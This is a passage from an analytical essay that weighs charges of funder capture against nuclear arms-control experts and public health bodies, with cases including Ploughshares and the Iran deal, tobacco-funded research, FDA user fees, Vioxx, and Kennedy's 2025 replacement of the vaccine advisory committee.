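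In *Setting the Record Straight*, the Ploughshares Fund replied that it had promoted negotiations with Iran long before Obama took office. It also pointed out that it opposed his $1 trillion plan for new nuclear weapons. In another statement, it said it was proud to have led a group that planned strategy on Iran, but had funded only about an eighth of its members over the previous five years.

These replies are good evidence against Rubin's version, at least as it applies to the experts. People who already favoured a deal did not get that opinion from the Obama White House, though Rhodes's staff may have supplied them with arguments. The Foreign Policy Association adds in a post that many of the experts had well-established expertise, and that presidents routinely organise support for their policies.

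The charge against Ploughshares is harder to dismiss. If seven-eighths of the strategy group took no money from the fund, the fund can't have bought their agreement. But the members joined because they wanted a deal, and they coordinated what they said, so their agreement was weaker evidence for a reporter than the same view from experts who had never met.

NPR's public editor, Elizabeth Jensen (2016), looked at 254 broadcast stories about the deal and classed 118 as neutral. The others quoted 160 people in favour and 102 against, so 61% of these voices favoured the deal. That share is hard to interpret without a similar count from a broadcaster that took no Ploughshares money. Jensen found no sign that the grant had influenced NPR's reporting, but many of the favourable experts had money from Ploughshares or belonged to its coalition, and NPR had not told listeners so.

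A grant of this size probably didn't buy NPR's coverage. Joseph Cirincione, the fund's president, wrote in HuffPost that corporations and foundations had given NPR almost $95 million that year, about 950 times as much as Ploughshares had. But NPR should have disclosed the grant, and it changed its rules to make editors responsible for checking lists of funders and adding disclosures (Poynter, 2017).

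Rhodes and Ploughshares both claimed credit for the deal's survival, and both had reasons to exaggerate. According to the Foreign Policy Association, opponents spent far more on lobbying, and public support fell during the debate. Brookings' *Deception and the Iran deal* also describes the opponents' campaign as at least equal to the administration's, though Brookings had taken money from Ploughshares. The Senate had voted 98 to 1 to let the deal stand unless Congress passed a resolution against it. Opponents needed 60 votes in the Senate to pass one, so supporters had to hold only 41 senators. If the campaign for the deal changed the outcome, it was probably by persuading a few undecided senators.

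### What happens when a big donor leaves

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of nuclear policy work, announced that it would stop funding the field. It had held a position somewhat like Open Philanthropy's in AI safety. Its departure offers a test of whether experts' opinions depended on its money. If they did, we would expect those experts to change their opinions or leave the field.

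Fewer jobs would show only that the MacArthur Foundation had been paying salaries. The capture charge would gain support if those who stayed moved towards their new funders' views, or if supporters of disarmament left at a higher rate than equally qualified colleagues. It would lose support if the field shrank but kept the same mix of opinions. Even a clear change in opinion would be hard to interpret because Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while MacArthur was winding down its grants, and the invasion gave everyone in the field a new reason to reconsider nuclear deterrence.

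The earlier departure of two funders is weak evidence against the charge. Ford and the W. Alton Jones Foundation withdrew from nuclear security in the 1990s, when foundation money for security research fell substantially. Yet in 2015 Ploughshares thanked nearly 70 organisations for their part in the Iran campaign. Support for arms control therefore did not depend on those two donors, although others, including MacArthur, may have kept it going.

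A Wilson Center publication says that MacArthur and the Hewlett Foundation left because they saw no measurable progress towards their policy goals, and that many funded projects had little effect on nuclear-armed states. The foundations evidently did not capture the policy, whatever they did to the experts. Their reason for leaving also suggests that they wanted policy change as well as knowledge, so an expert who concluded that the existing arsenal was about right might have had trouble keeping their support.

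When foundations leave, the remaining funders gain influence without spending more. If a think tank's nuclear programme gets $500,000 from foundations and $500,000 from a defence ministry, and the foundations leave, the ministry's share rises from half of the funding to all of it. This makes the charge against foundations less plausible and Egeland and Pelopidas's charge more plausible.

### The arms controllers of 1960

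Adler's 1992 history describes a small, well-connected and influential epistemic community, in Haas's sense. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, its strategists, economists and physicists, many of them at Harvard, MIT or the RAND Corporation, developed the modern theory of arms control. The group, which included the economist Thomas Schelling, argued that enemies could keep their weapons and still cooperate to make war less likely, whereas most people who disliked the arms race wanted disarmament.

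In this theory, the most dangerous weapons are those that give a country a reason to strike first. If each side can retaliate after any attack, neither gains by starting a war. Defending cities against missiles can therefore be dangerous, because a country with a good defence might think it could attack first and then stop the few missiles its enemy had left. Fearing this, the enemy would build more missiles or might strike before the defence was ready.

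Some members of the group joined or advised the Kennedy administration, which set up an arms control agency in 1961. They also argued their case to Soviet scientists at private conferences. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument against missile defences. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences.

A modern critic could easily have accused this group of capture. The US Air Force had created RAND and paid for most of its work. Members knew one another well, moved in and out of government, and used much the same language that later disturbed Cohn. Yet they argued against missile defences that part of the military and several contractors wanted. "Strategic stability" was a poor term for discussing civilian deaths, but American and Soviet experts who agreed on little else could use it to negotiate.

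It is less certain that they improved policy. The treaty probably spared both countries an expensive race to build defences, but each kept adding warheads for years. Someone who shared Team B's view could argue that Moscow signed for its own reasons and never accepted the theory. Adler also gives politicians a large role, because they chose which of the experts' ideas to use. The case does show that experts with close ties, government money and a shared vocabulary can still give advice their funders dislike.

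### Which charge fits best

The charge that best fits arms control experts is that funders with a stake in nuclear weapons have narrowed the debate. This isn't quite Stigler's charge, because the main captor would be the state rather than industry. It would work mostly through the choice of people and questions, as epistemic capture usually does. Analysts have admitted to censoring themselves, and government funding far exceeds everyone else's.

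The concept of capture doesn't fit these cases because there is no clear baseline for comparison. No one knows what these experts would recommend without the money, and an elected government may be entitled to pay for advice that supports its policy. Cohn and Team B both described real or plausible habits of thought, but neither identified anyone who had imposed them. Ploughshares was a committed donor with a conclusion in mind, but it gathered people who already agreed with it, and its opponents had more money.

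A researcher could test Egeland and Pelopidas's charge more directly within a single think tank by asking analysts with secure general funding and colleagues who depend on successive defence contracts to assess the same proposed treaty. If the two groups held similar views when they were hired, a consistent difference between their assessments would be better evidence of the money's effect than a list of donors.

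## The three charges against public health experts

Lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release internal files that show what they wanted when they funded experts. Critics of arms control experts mostly have to infer funders' aims from whom they paid. The tobacco case is therefore a useful standard for judging the charges against drug regulators, epidemiologists and vaccine advisers, for which there is much less evidence.

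### What the tobacco companies paid for

In January 1954, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies placed a statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to support research into smoking and health. The organisation they created, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, gave scientists roughly $300 million over four decades. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a distinguished geneticist who already thought heredity explained much of cancer. Many of the grants paid for respectable biology that had little to do with cigarettes. Company lawyers chose some of the other projects with lawsuits in mind.

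A 1969 memo from the files of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contains the sentence "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that tobacco companies had defrauded the public for decades, partly through their research organisations. Carpenter and Moss require anyone who alleges capture to show intent. Most can't, but the tobacco companies' intent is on record.

The link between the money and individual authors' conclusions is also unusually clear. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. We can't tell from these figures whether the companies bought these opinions or found people who already held them. Either way, the industry-linked reviews are very weak evidence that second-hand smoke is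 harmless.

The tobacco companies had a great deal of money and a documented plan, and they influenced many scientists, but they failed to change the main conclusion about smoking. Before the US surgeon general appointed a committee on smoking in 1962, the industry, like several health organisations, could strike any name from the list of candidates. About half of the ten scientists appointed were smokers. In 1964 the committee concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. The industry had more success with Congress, which did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009.

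### Who pays for drug reviews

Drug companies openly pay the FDA, their American regulator, because the law requires it. In 1992, after patients and manufacturers complained that the FDA took too long to review new drugs, Congress let the agency charge companies for reviews. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. According to the agency's budget figures, fees now cover about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs and nearly half of its total budget.

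A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency doesn't lose the money by rejecting an application. But it does depend on the industry as a whole. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies. POGO's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding* quotes the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who calls the system "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda". POGO, the watchdog group that also criticised the AI fellowships, complains that the negotiations have put speed ahead of checking that drugs work safely.

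This would be corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens a rule meant to protect the public. *Corrosive Capture?* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) says the FDA looks like a natural candidate because it decides whether a product can be sold at all and oversees a drug industry with a global market approaching $1 trillion.

Carpenter's research gives the charge some support. In 2008 he and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline ran into serious safety problems more often than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines may have made reviewers hurry, though riskier drugs may also have taken longer to review. An earlier study by Carpenter and others found that approvals became faster as the agency hired more staff, whether fees or taxes paid for them. That suggests the deadlines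 matter more than the source of the money, and Congress could change the deadlines without giving up the fees.

Slow drug approval also does harm. If a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to about 500 deaths that the drug could have prevented. A critic who calls fast approval a sign of capture has to show that the extra harm from unsafe drugs exceeds the harm from waiting. Patients with untreatable illnesses often want the FDA to move faster than it does.

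In *Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA*, an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter said capture fails to account for most of the FDA's history, because the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of its growing powers. He attributes much of that power to the FDA's reputation with several audiences, and an agency that needs doctors and patients to trust it has a reason to resist the companies that pay it.

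### Vioxx, step by step

By one estimate, Merck's painkiller Vioxx may have caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks in the United States alone. In a law review, Goozner attributed the FDA's decline to "industry capture", and British critics said much the same of Britain's regulator, the Medicines Control Agency.

Heims and Moxon reconstructed 13 British regulatory decisions made between 1999 and 2004 and found only limited capture. They read 1,680 press articles, 68 documents from the regulators and their advisers (some obtained under freedom of information law), and about 100 other official and scientific documents. They read this material in chronological order so that knowing about later events would not bias their view of earlier ones.

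For each step in a kind of capture, they listed the traces it should leave, then asked whether each trace *had* to be there if the step took place and whether anything else could explain it. For example, an industry that overwhelms a regulator with information must have sent a lot of it. But the law requires companies to submit a lot of information anyway, so a large delivery proves little. It would be harder to find an innocent explanation if officials repeated a company's claims as fact and dismissed its critics without giving reasons.

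| Kind of capture | What fitted the charge | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving door | Michael Langman, a member of the advisory committee, worked for Merck as a consultant and led a trial of Vioxx | The committee's position stayed consistent, and nothing suggests that he changed it |
| Information overload | Merck supplied 270 volumes of studies | Officials assessed them competently, asked for more and also used independent research |
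| Cultural capture | Officials shared Merck's preference for randomised trials and questioned studies that helped Merck less hard | They took critics' studies seriously and added warnings because of them |

The newspapers had focused most on Langman's position. He left the room when the committee discussed licensing the drug. In December 2001 the chair asked him to stay for a discussion of new safety concerns because he was an expert on such painkillers, but he took no part in the decision. At that meeting the committee recommended stronger warnings, the opposite of what a captured committee would be expected to do. But Heims and Moxon had no full transcripts and could not rule out private conversations. They also say the regulator's delay of more than six months in adding the warnings might reflect pressure from Merck behind the scenes.

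Some of the evidence concerns what the regulator counted as good science. In 2000 a large trial found heart attacks in 0.4% of patients taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Either Vioxx had quadrupled the risk or naproxen had cut it by three-quarters. Merck argued for the second explanation, although that would have made naproxen far better than aspirin at preventing heart attacks. Studies of ordinary patients increasingly suggested that Vioxx raised the risk, but British officials, like Merck, wanted another randomised trial before drawing a firm conclusion.

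Most medical scientists also prefer randomised trials, with good reason, since one exposed the deadly heart drugs of the 1980s. But companies run most of the trials of their own products, so a regulator that waits for the best kind of evidence may be waiting for the manufacturer to provide it. Heims and Moxon call this a systemic influence, not capture by Merck. It helped Merck without requiring anyone at the regulator to like the company or owe it anything.

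Like the FDA, the British regulator relied on industry fees. Heims and Moxon found no sign that worries about fees affected the decisions on Vioxx. They acknowledge that fees could instead influence how a regulator organises all its work, a possibility that also matters for the FDA but that nobody would see by examining a single drug.

### Groupthink in Britain

In October 2021 two House of Commons committees published a joint report on the government's response to COVID-19. They described the early decisions on lockdown and social distancing, and the scientific advice behind them, as one of the most important public health failures in British history. Ministers and scientists had planned for influenza, which they assumed would spread through most of the population whatever anyone did, so they were slow to consider stopping the virus altogether, as several East Asian countries were trying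 to do. The committees blamed this partly on "groupthink" and regretted that so few experts from abroad had taken part.

One of the two chairs, Jeremy Hunt, had been health secretary from 2012 to 2018, while officials were preparing the influenza plans. He had a reason to spread the blame, but he also knew the system well. The official COVID-19 inquiry, led by a retired judge, also found groupthink in the planning when it reported in 2024.

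Groupthink resembles cultural capture because it involves a shared outlook, similar backgrounds and too little attention to outsiders. But Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *New Conceptions of Capture*, describe cultural capture as influence *by industry*, and it is hard to see which industry this would have been. Airlines and pubs wanted to stay open, but the influenza plans were years old and the scientists had little reason to care about either industry. The scientists seem to have got their outlook from one another and from their training, so "groupthink" is the more accurate word. The remedy is also different, since adding a Korean or Taiwanese epidemiologist to the advisory group might have made a difference, but banning outside interests would not have.

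### The Great Barrington Declaration

American experts soon faced the opposite complaint, that they were too attached to restrictions. On 4 October 2020, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard published the Great Barrington Declaration. They proposed that people at low risk return to normal life and build immunity through infection, while governments focused on protecting the old and the sick.

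Four days later Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), emailed Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious disease institute. Collins called the three professors "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for "a quick and devastating published take down" of their argument. After the emails became public in late 2021, the declaration's supporters cited them as proof that officials had suppressed a legitimate scientific view.

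Collins was asking for a published rebuttal, which is how scientists normally disagree, and he had serious arguments. Many old people live with younger relatives or depend on carers who could infect them, and the declaration gave little detail on how to separate the two groups. Vaccines were only months away, so people who avoided infection that autumn could stay uninfected until they were vaccinated. About 80 researchers made a similar case in *The Lancet* within two weeks, and many more signed later.

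The word "fringe" is harder to defend, because it concerned the authors' standing, which was high, instead of their argument. In 2023 Collins said that public health officials had attached "infinite value" to stopping the disease and none to the disruption of people's lives, livelihoods and schooling. He was describing, as an insider, a narrow outlook much like the one the British committees had described from outside. His admission supports the complaint that officials gave too little weight to some of the harms, but not the claim that the declaration's plan would have worked.

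No industry backed this outlook either. Vaccine makers, whom some critics point to, would have gained little from the lockdowns that preceded vaccines. The declaration's opponents, in turn, objected that a free-market think tank had hosted its three authors. That is equally weak evidence, since the three had published similar views before they met there.

Epistemic capture fits better, because Collins and Fauci controlled research money. A young epidemiologist who agreed with the declaration might reasonably have kept quiet for fear of losing a grant. Showing that this fear was justified would require comparing the later grants of scientists who signed with those of similar scientists who didn't. Bhattacharya became director of the NIH in 2025, so researchers could now test for pressure in the opposite direction. If epidemiologists who rely on NIH grants have since grown noticeably more critical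 of lockdowns than those with other funding, that would suggest that whoever runs the agency influences what scientists are willing to say.

### The malaria chief's memo

Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), made a more direct charge against a funder in a memo to the WHO's director-general, which *The New York Times* reported in February 2008. He complained that the Gates Foundation's growing dominance of malaria research risked stifling the diversity of scientists' views. Many leading malaria scientists, he wrote, were locked up in a "cartel" in which each one's funding was linked to the others'. Because they all had a reason to protect one another's work, he said, the WHO was struggling to get independent reviews. He also said that the foundation made its decisions in private and was accountable only to itself.

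Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, rejected this conclusion. He said that the foundation did not hold the scientists it supported captive and that it encouraged a lot of outside review.

That answers the charge only if the reviewers were independent. If the foundation already funded most of the qualified people, it could send every proposal to outside experts and still get reviews from members of the cartel Kochi described. Grant records would show how often one grantee reviewed another's work. Kochi had his own interest in the matter, since the foundation was becoming a rival to the WHO in setting malaria policy, which was part of his complaint.

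Kochi's main example was a plan to give babies in Africa an old malaria drug at their routine vaccination visits. He thought the case for it was getting weaker, and said scientists backed by the foundation had reacted aggressively to the WHO's doubts. In 2009 a pooled analysis of six trials found that the treatment reduced cases of malaria in the first year of life by about 30%. The WHO recommended it the following year for parts of Africa where the drug still worked well.

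This evidence suggests that the foundation's scientists were largely right about the treatment, though the foundation had paid for much of the research. Kochi could still have been right about the field, since the WHO needed independent reviewers to judge the idea.

Kochi's memo fits the charge of epistemic capture better than anything else in public health. In it, Kochi names a funder, a channel and a specific policy dispute. But there is no baseline for comparison, because malaria research had been short of money for decades. Without the Gates Foundation, malaria scientists might have been more independent, but there would have been fewer of them and fewer trials to debate.

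### Seventeen dismissals

On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (KFF, 2025). The committee recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when, and insurers and some states rely on its process to decide what to cover. Kennedy, who had campaigned against vaccines for years, called its members a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". He was accusing them of regulatory capture, and he used the charge to remove them without first showing that any particular recommendation was wrong.

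At his confirmation hearing that January, he had said that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts of interest. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* (2025) traces the figure to a 2009 audit of disclosure forms from all the advisory bodies of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The audit found omissions on 97% of the forms, but someone who leaves a box blank may have no conflict. But the audit also found that the CDC had often failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts.

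In *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025) counted the conflicts that members reported at the committee's 99 voting meetings from 2000 to 2024, using a database that Kennedy's own department had created. They say Kennedy's figure came from a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine, so accounts of the figure's origin differ.

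| Share of voting members at an average meeting | 2000–07 | 2008–15 | 2016–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported conflict | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| Research support | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Consulting | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Stock, royalties or ownership | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The share of members reporting a conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024, so Kennedy's complaint would have had much more force a quarter of a century earlier. An average meeting in the last period had 13.6 voting members, of whom fewer than one reported a conflict. If the 97% figure had been right, about 13 would have. Most of the remaining conflicts were research grants, which often go to the people who know most about vaccines. Members are also supposed to stay out of discussions and votes on any product in which they have a current conflict.

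The study counts only the conflicts that members reported. It may also overstate their number, because members sometimes listed past ties and the agencies may have broadened their definitions over time. In a comment quoted in CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*, Lurie, a former FDA official, agreed with Kennedy that conflicts matter but said they were not present at substantial levels.

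The committee's members had few financial conflicts, but they could still have been culturally captured, by being too trusting of manufacturers or too ready to assume that another vaccine is always a good thing. Kennedy, however, alleged profit, and the data count heavily against that. Yackee found that groups who lost in FDA rulemaking were more likely to call it captured, which is also a reason for caution about a charge from one of the committee's long-standing opponents.

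The government later offered something closer to a baseline when its lawyers argued in court that the United States had been "a high outlier in the international community" in the number of vaccines it recommended (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). This comparison could reveal excessive recommendations, but other rich countries sometimes leave out a vaccine because it costs too much for the benefit, or because the disease is rarer there or easier to detect early. To show capture, someone would have to examine each difference and find vaccines that American children don't need and that the old committee recommended to please manufacturers.

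### The replacement committee

Many of the people Kennedy chose had criticised vaccines. The new committee voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn and weakened its recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children without putting the change to the committee.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked the new childhood vaccine schedule, suspended the committee's votes and stayed 13 appointments (NPR, *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies*, 2026). He found that Kennedy had not followed the law that requires advisory committees to be balanced. Murphy wrote that only six of the 15 members at the time appeared to have any meaningful experience in vaccines, "even under the most generous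 reading". *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026) describes members who did not know whether the committee still existed.

The administration appealed only the ruling on appointments. At the hearing on 6 October, the chief judge of the appeals court said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the 13 members, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The court did not rule that day. By then the committee had cancelled two meetings, and the government's lawyer said it could not function while any new appointment might end up in court.

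Epistemic capture describes this new committee better than regulatory capture described the old one. Kennedy had a settled view, came from a movement that shared it, and chose advisers who largely agreed with him. His selection is on the public record, unlike the invented example of the six engineers and the founder whose house burned down. But Murphy ruled on procedure and qualifications, not on whether the committee's recommendations were medically right. The hepatitis B vote would have to be judged on evidence about newborns.

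Each side also accuses the other of taking money or serving a cause. A lawyer for Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to lead, called the pediatricians' academy "deeply conflicted". According to *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*, an article in the group's newsletter, The Defender, the academy receives funding from Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi. That funding doesn't affect whether Kennedy followed the law on advisory committees.

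### Capture or political control?

Kennedy is a member of the government, and governments are entitled to change policy. Malone and Malone (2026), in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, point out that President Biden's environment chief removed the members of two scientific committees in 2021, and that a court rejected the dismissed advisers' claims. Robert Malone is defending his own position as one of Kennedy's appointees, but the precedent is real. If every such replacement counted as capture, the charge would apply to any new administration that chose its own advisers.

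In *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy* (2025), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who also developed the idea of information capture, treats political control as a separate problem. She argues that American law lets political officials control agency scientists at every stage of their work, whichever party is in power. These officials can usually keep their interventions secret by treating them as part of the agency's internal deliberations, and they also choose the outside scientists who review the work. As a result, agency scientists who have resisted this pressure often have no way to prove it.

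*Executive Capture of Agency Decisionmaking* (Whelan, 2022) gives examples of what it calls "executive capture" from the start of the pandemic. The first Trump administration pressed the FDA to authorise unproven treatments, stopped the CDC from holding public briefings and told it to change its advice on testing although health officials disagreed. The term puts a president who overrules his officials in the same category as a company that corrupts them, even though the president, unlike the company, is elected and can be voted out.

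Political control can still serve an industry. Wagner thinks that regulated companies benefit most from it in health and environmental policy, because they persuade political officials to intervene and also dominate the public comments that follow. Where that happens, an investigator should look for regulatory capture among the officials who gave the orders. This explanation fits Kennedy's changes poorly, since vaccine makers stood to lose sales from them.

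It is more useful to distinguish deciding policy from deciding what the evidence shows. Kennedy could have left the old committee in place, published its advice and explained why he rejected it. Voters would then have known that the decision was his. Replacing the members let him present a political choice as expert advice. An official who wanted *more* vaccines than the evidence supported could do the same.

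Wagner proposes that agencies document who contributed to a scientific analysis and how they carried it out, and that judges give more weight to findings with such a record. This would help most where officials interfere in private, as with the testing advice in 2020. It would have helped the vaccine committee less, because Kennedy replaced its members publicly.
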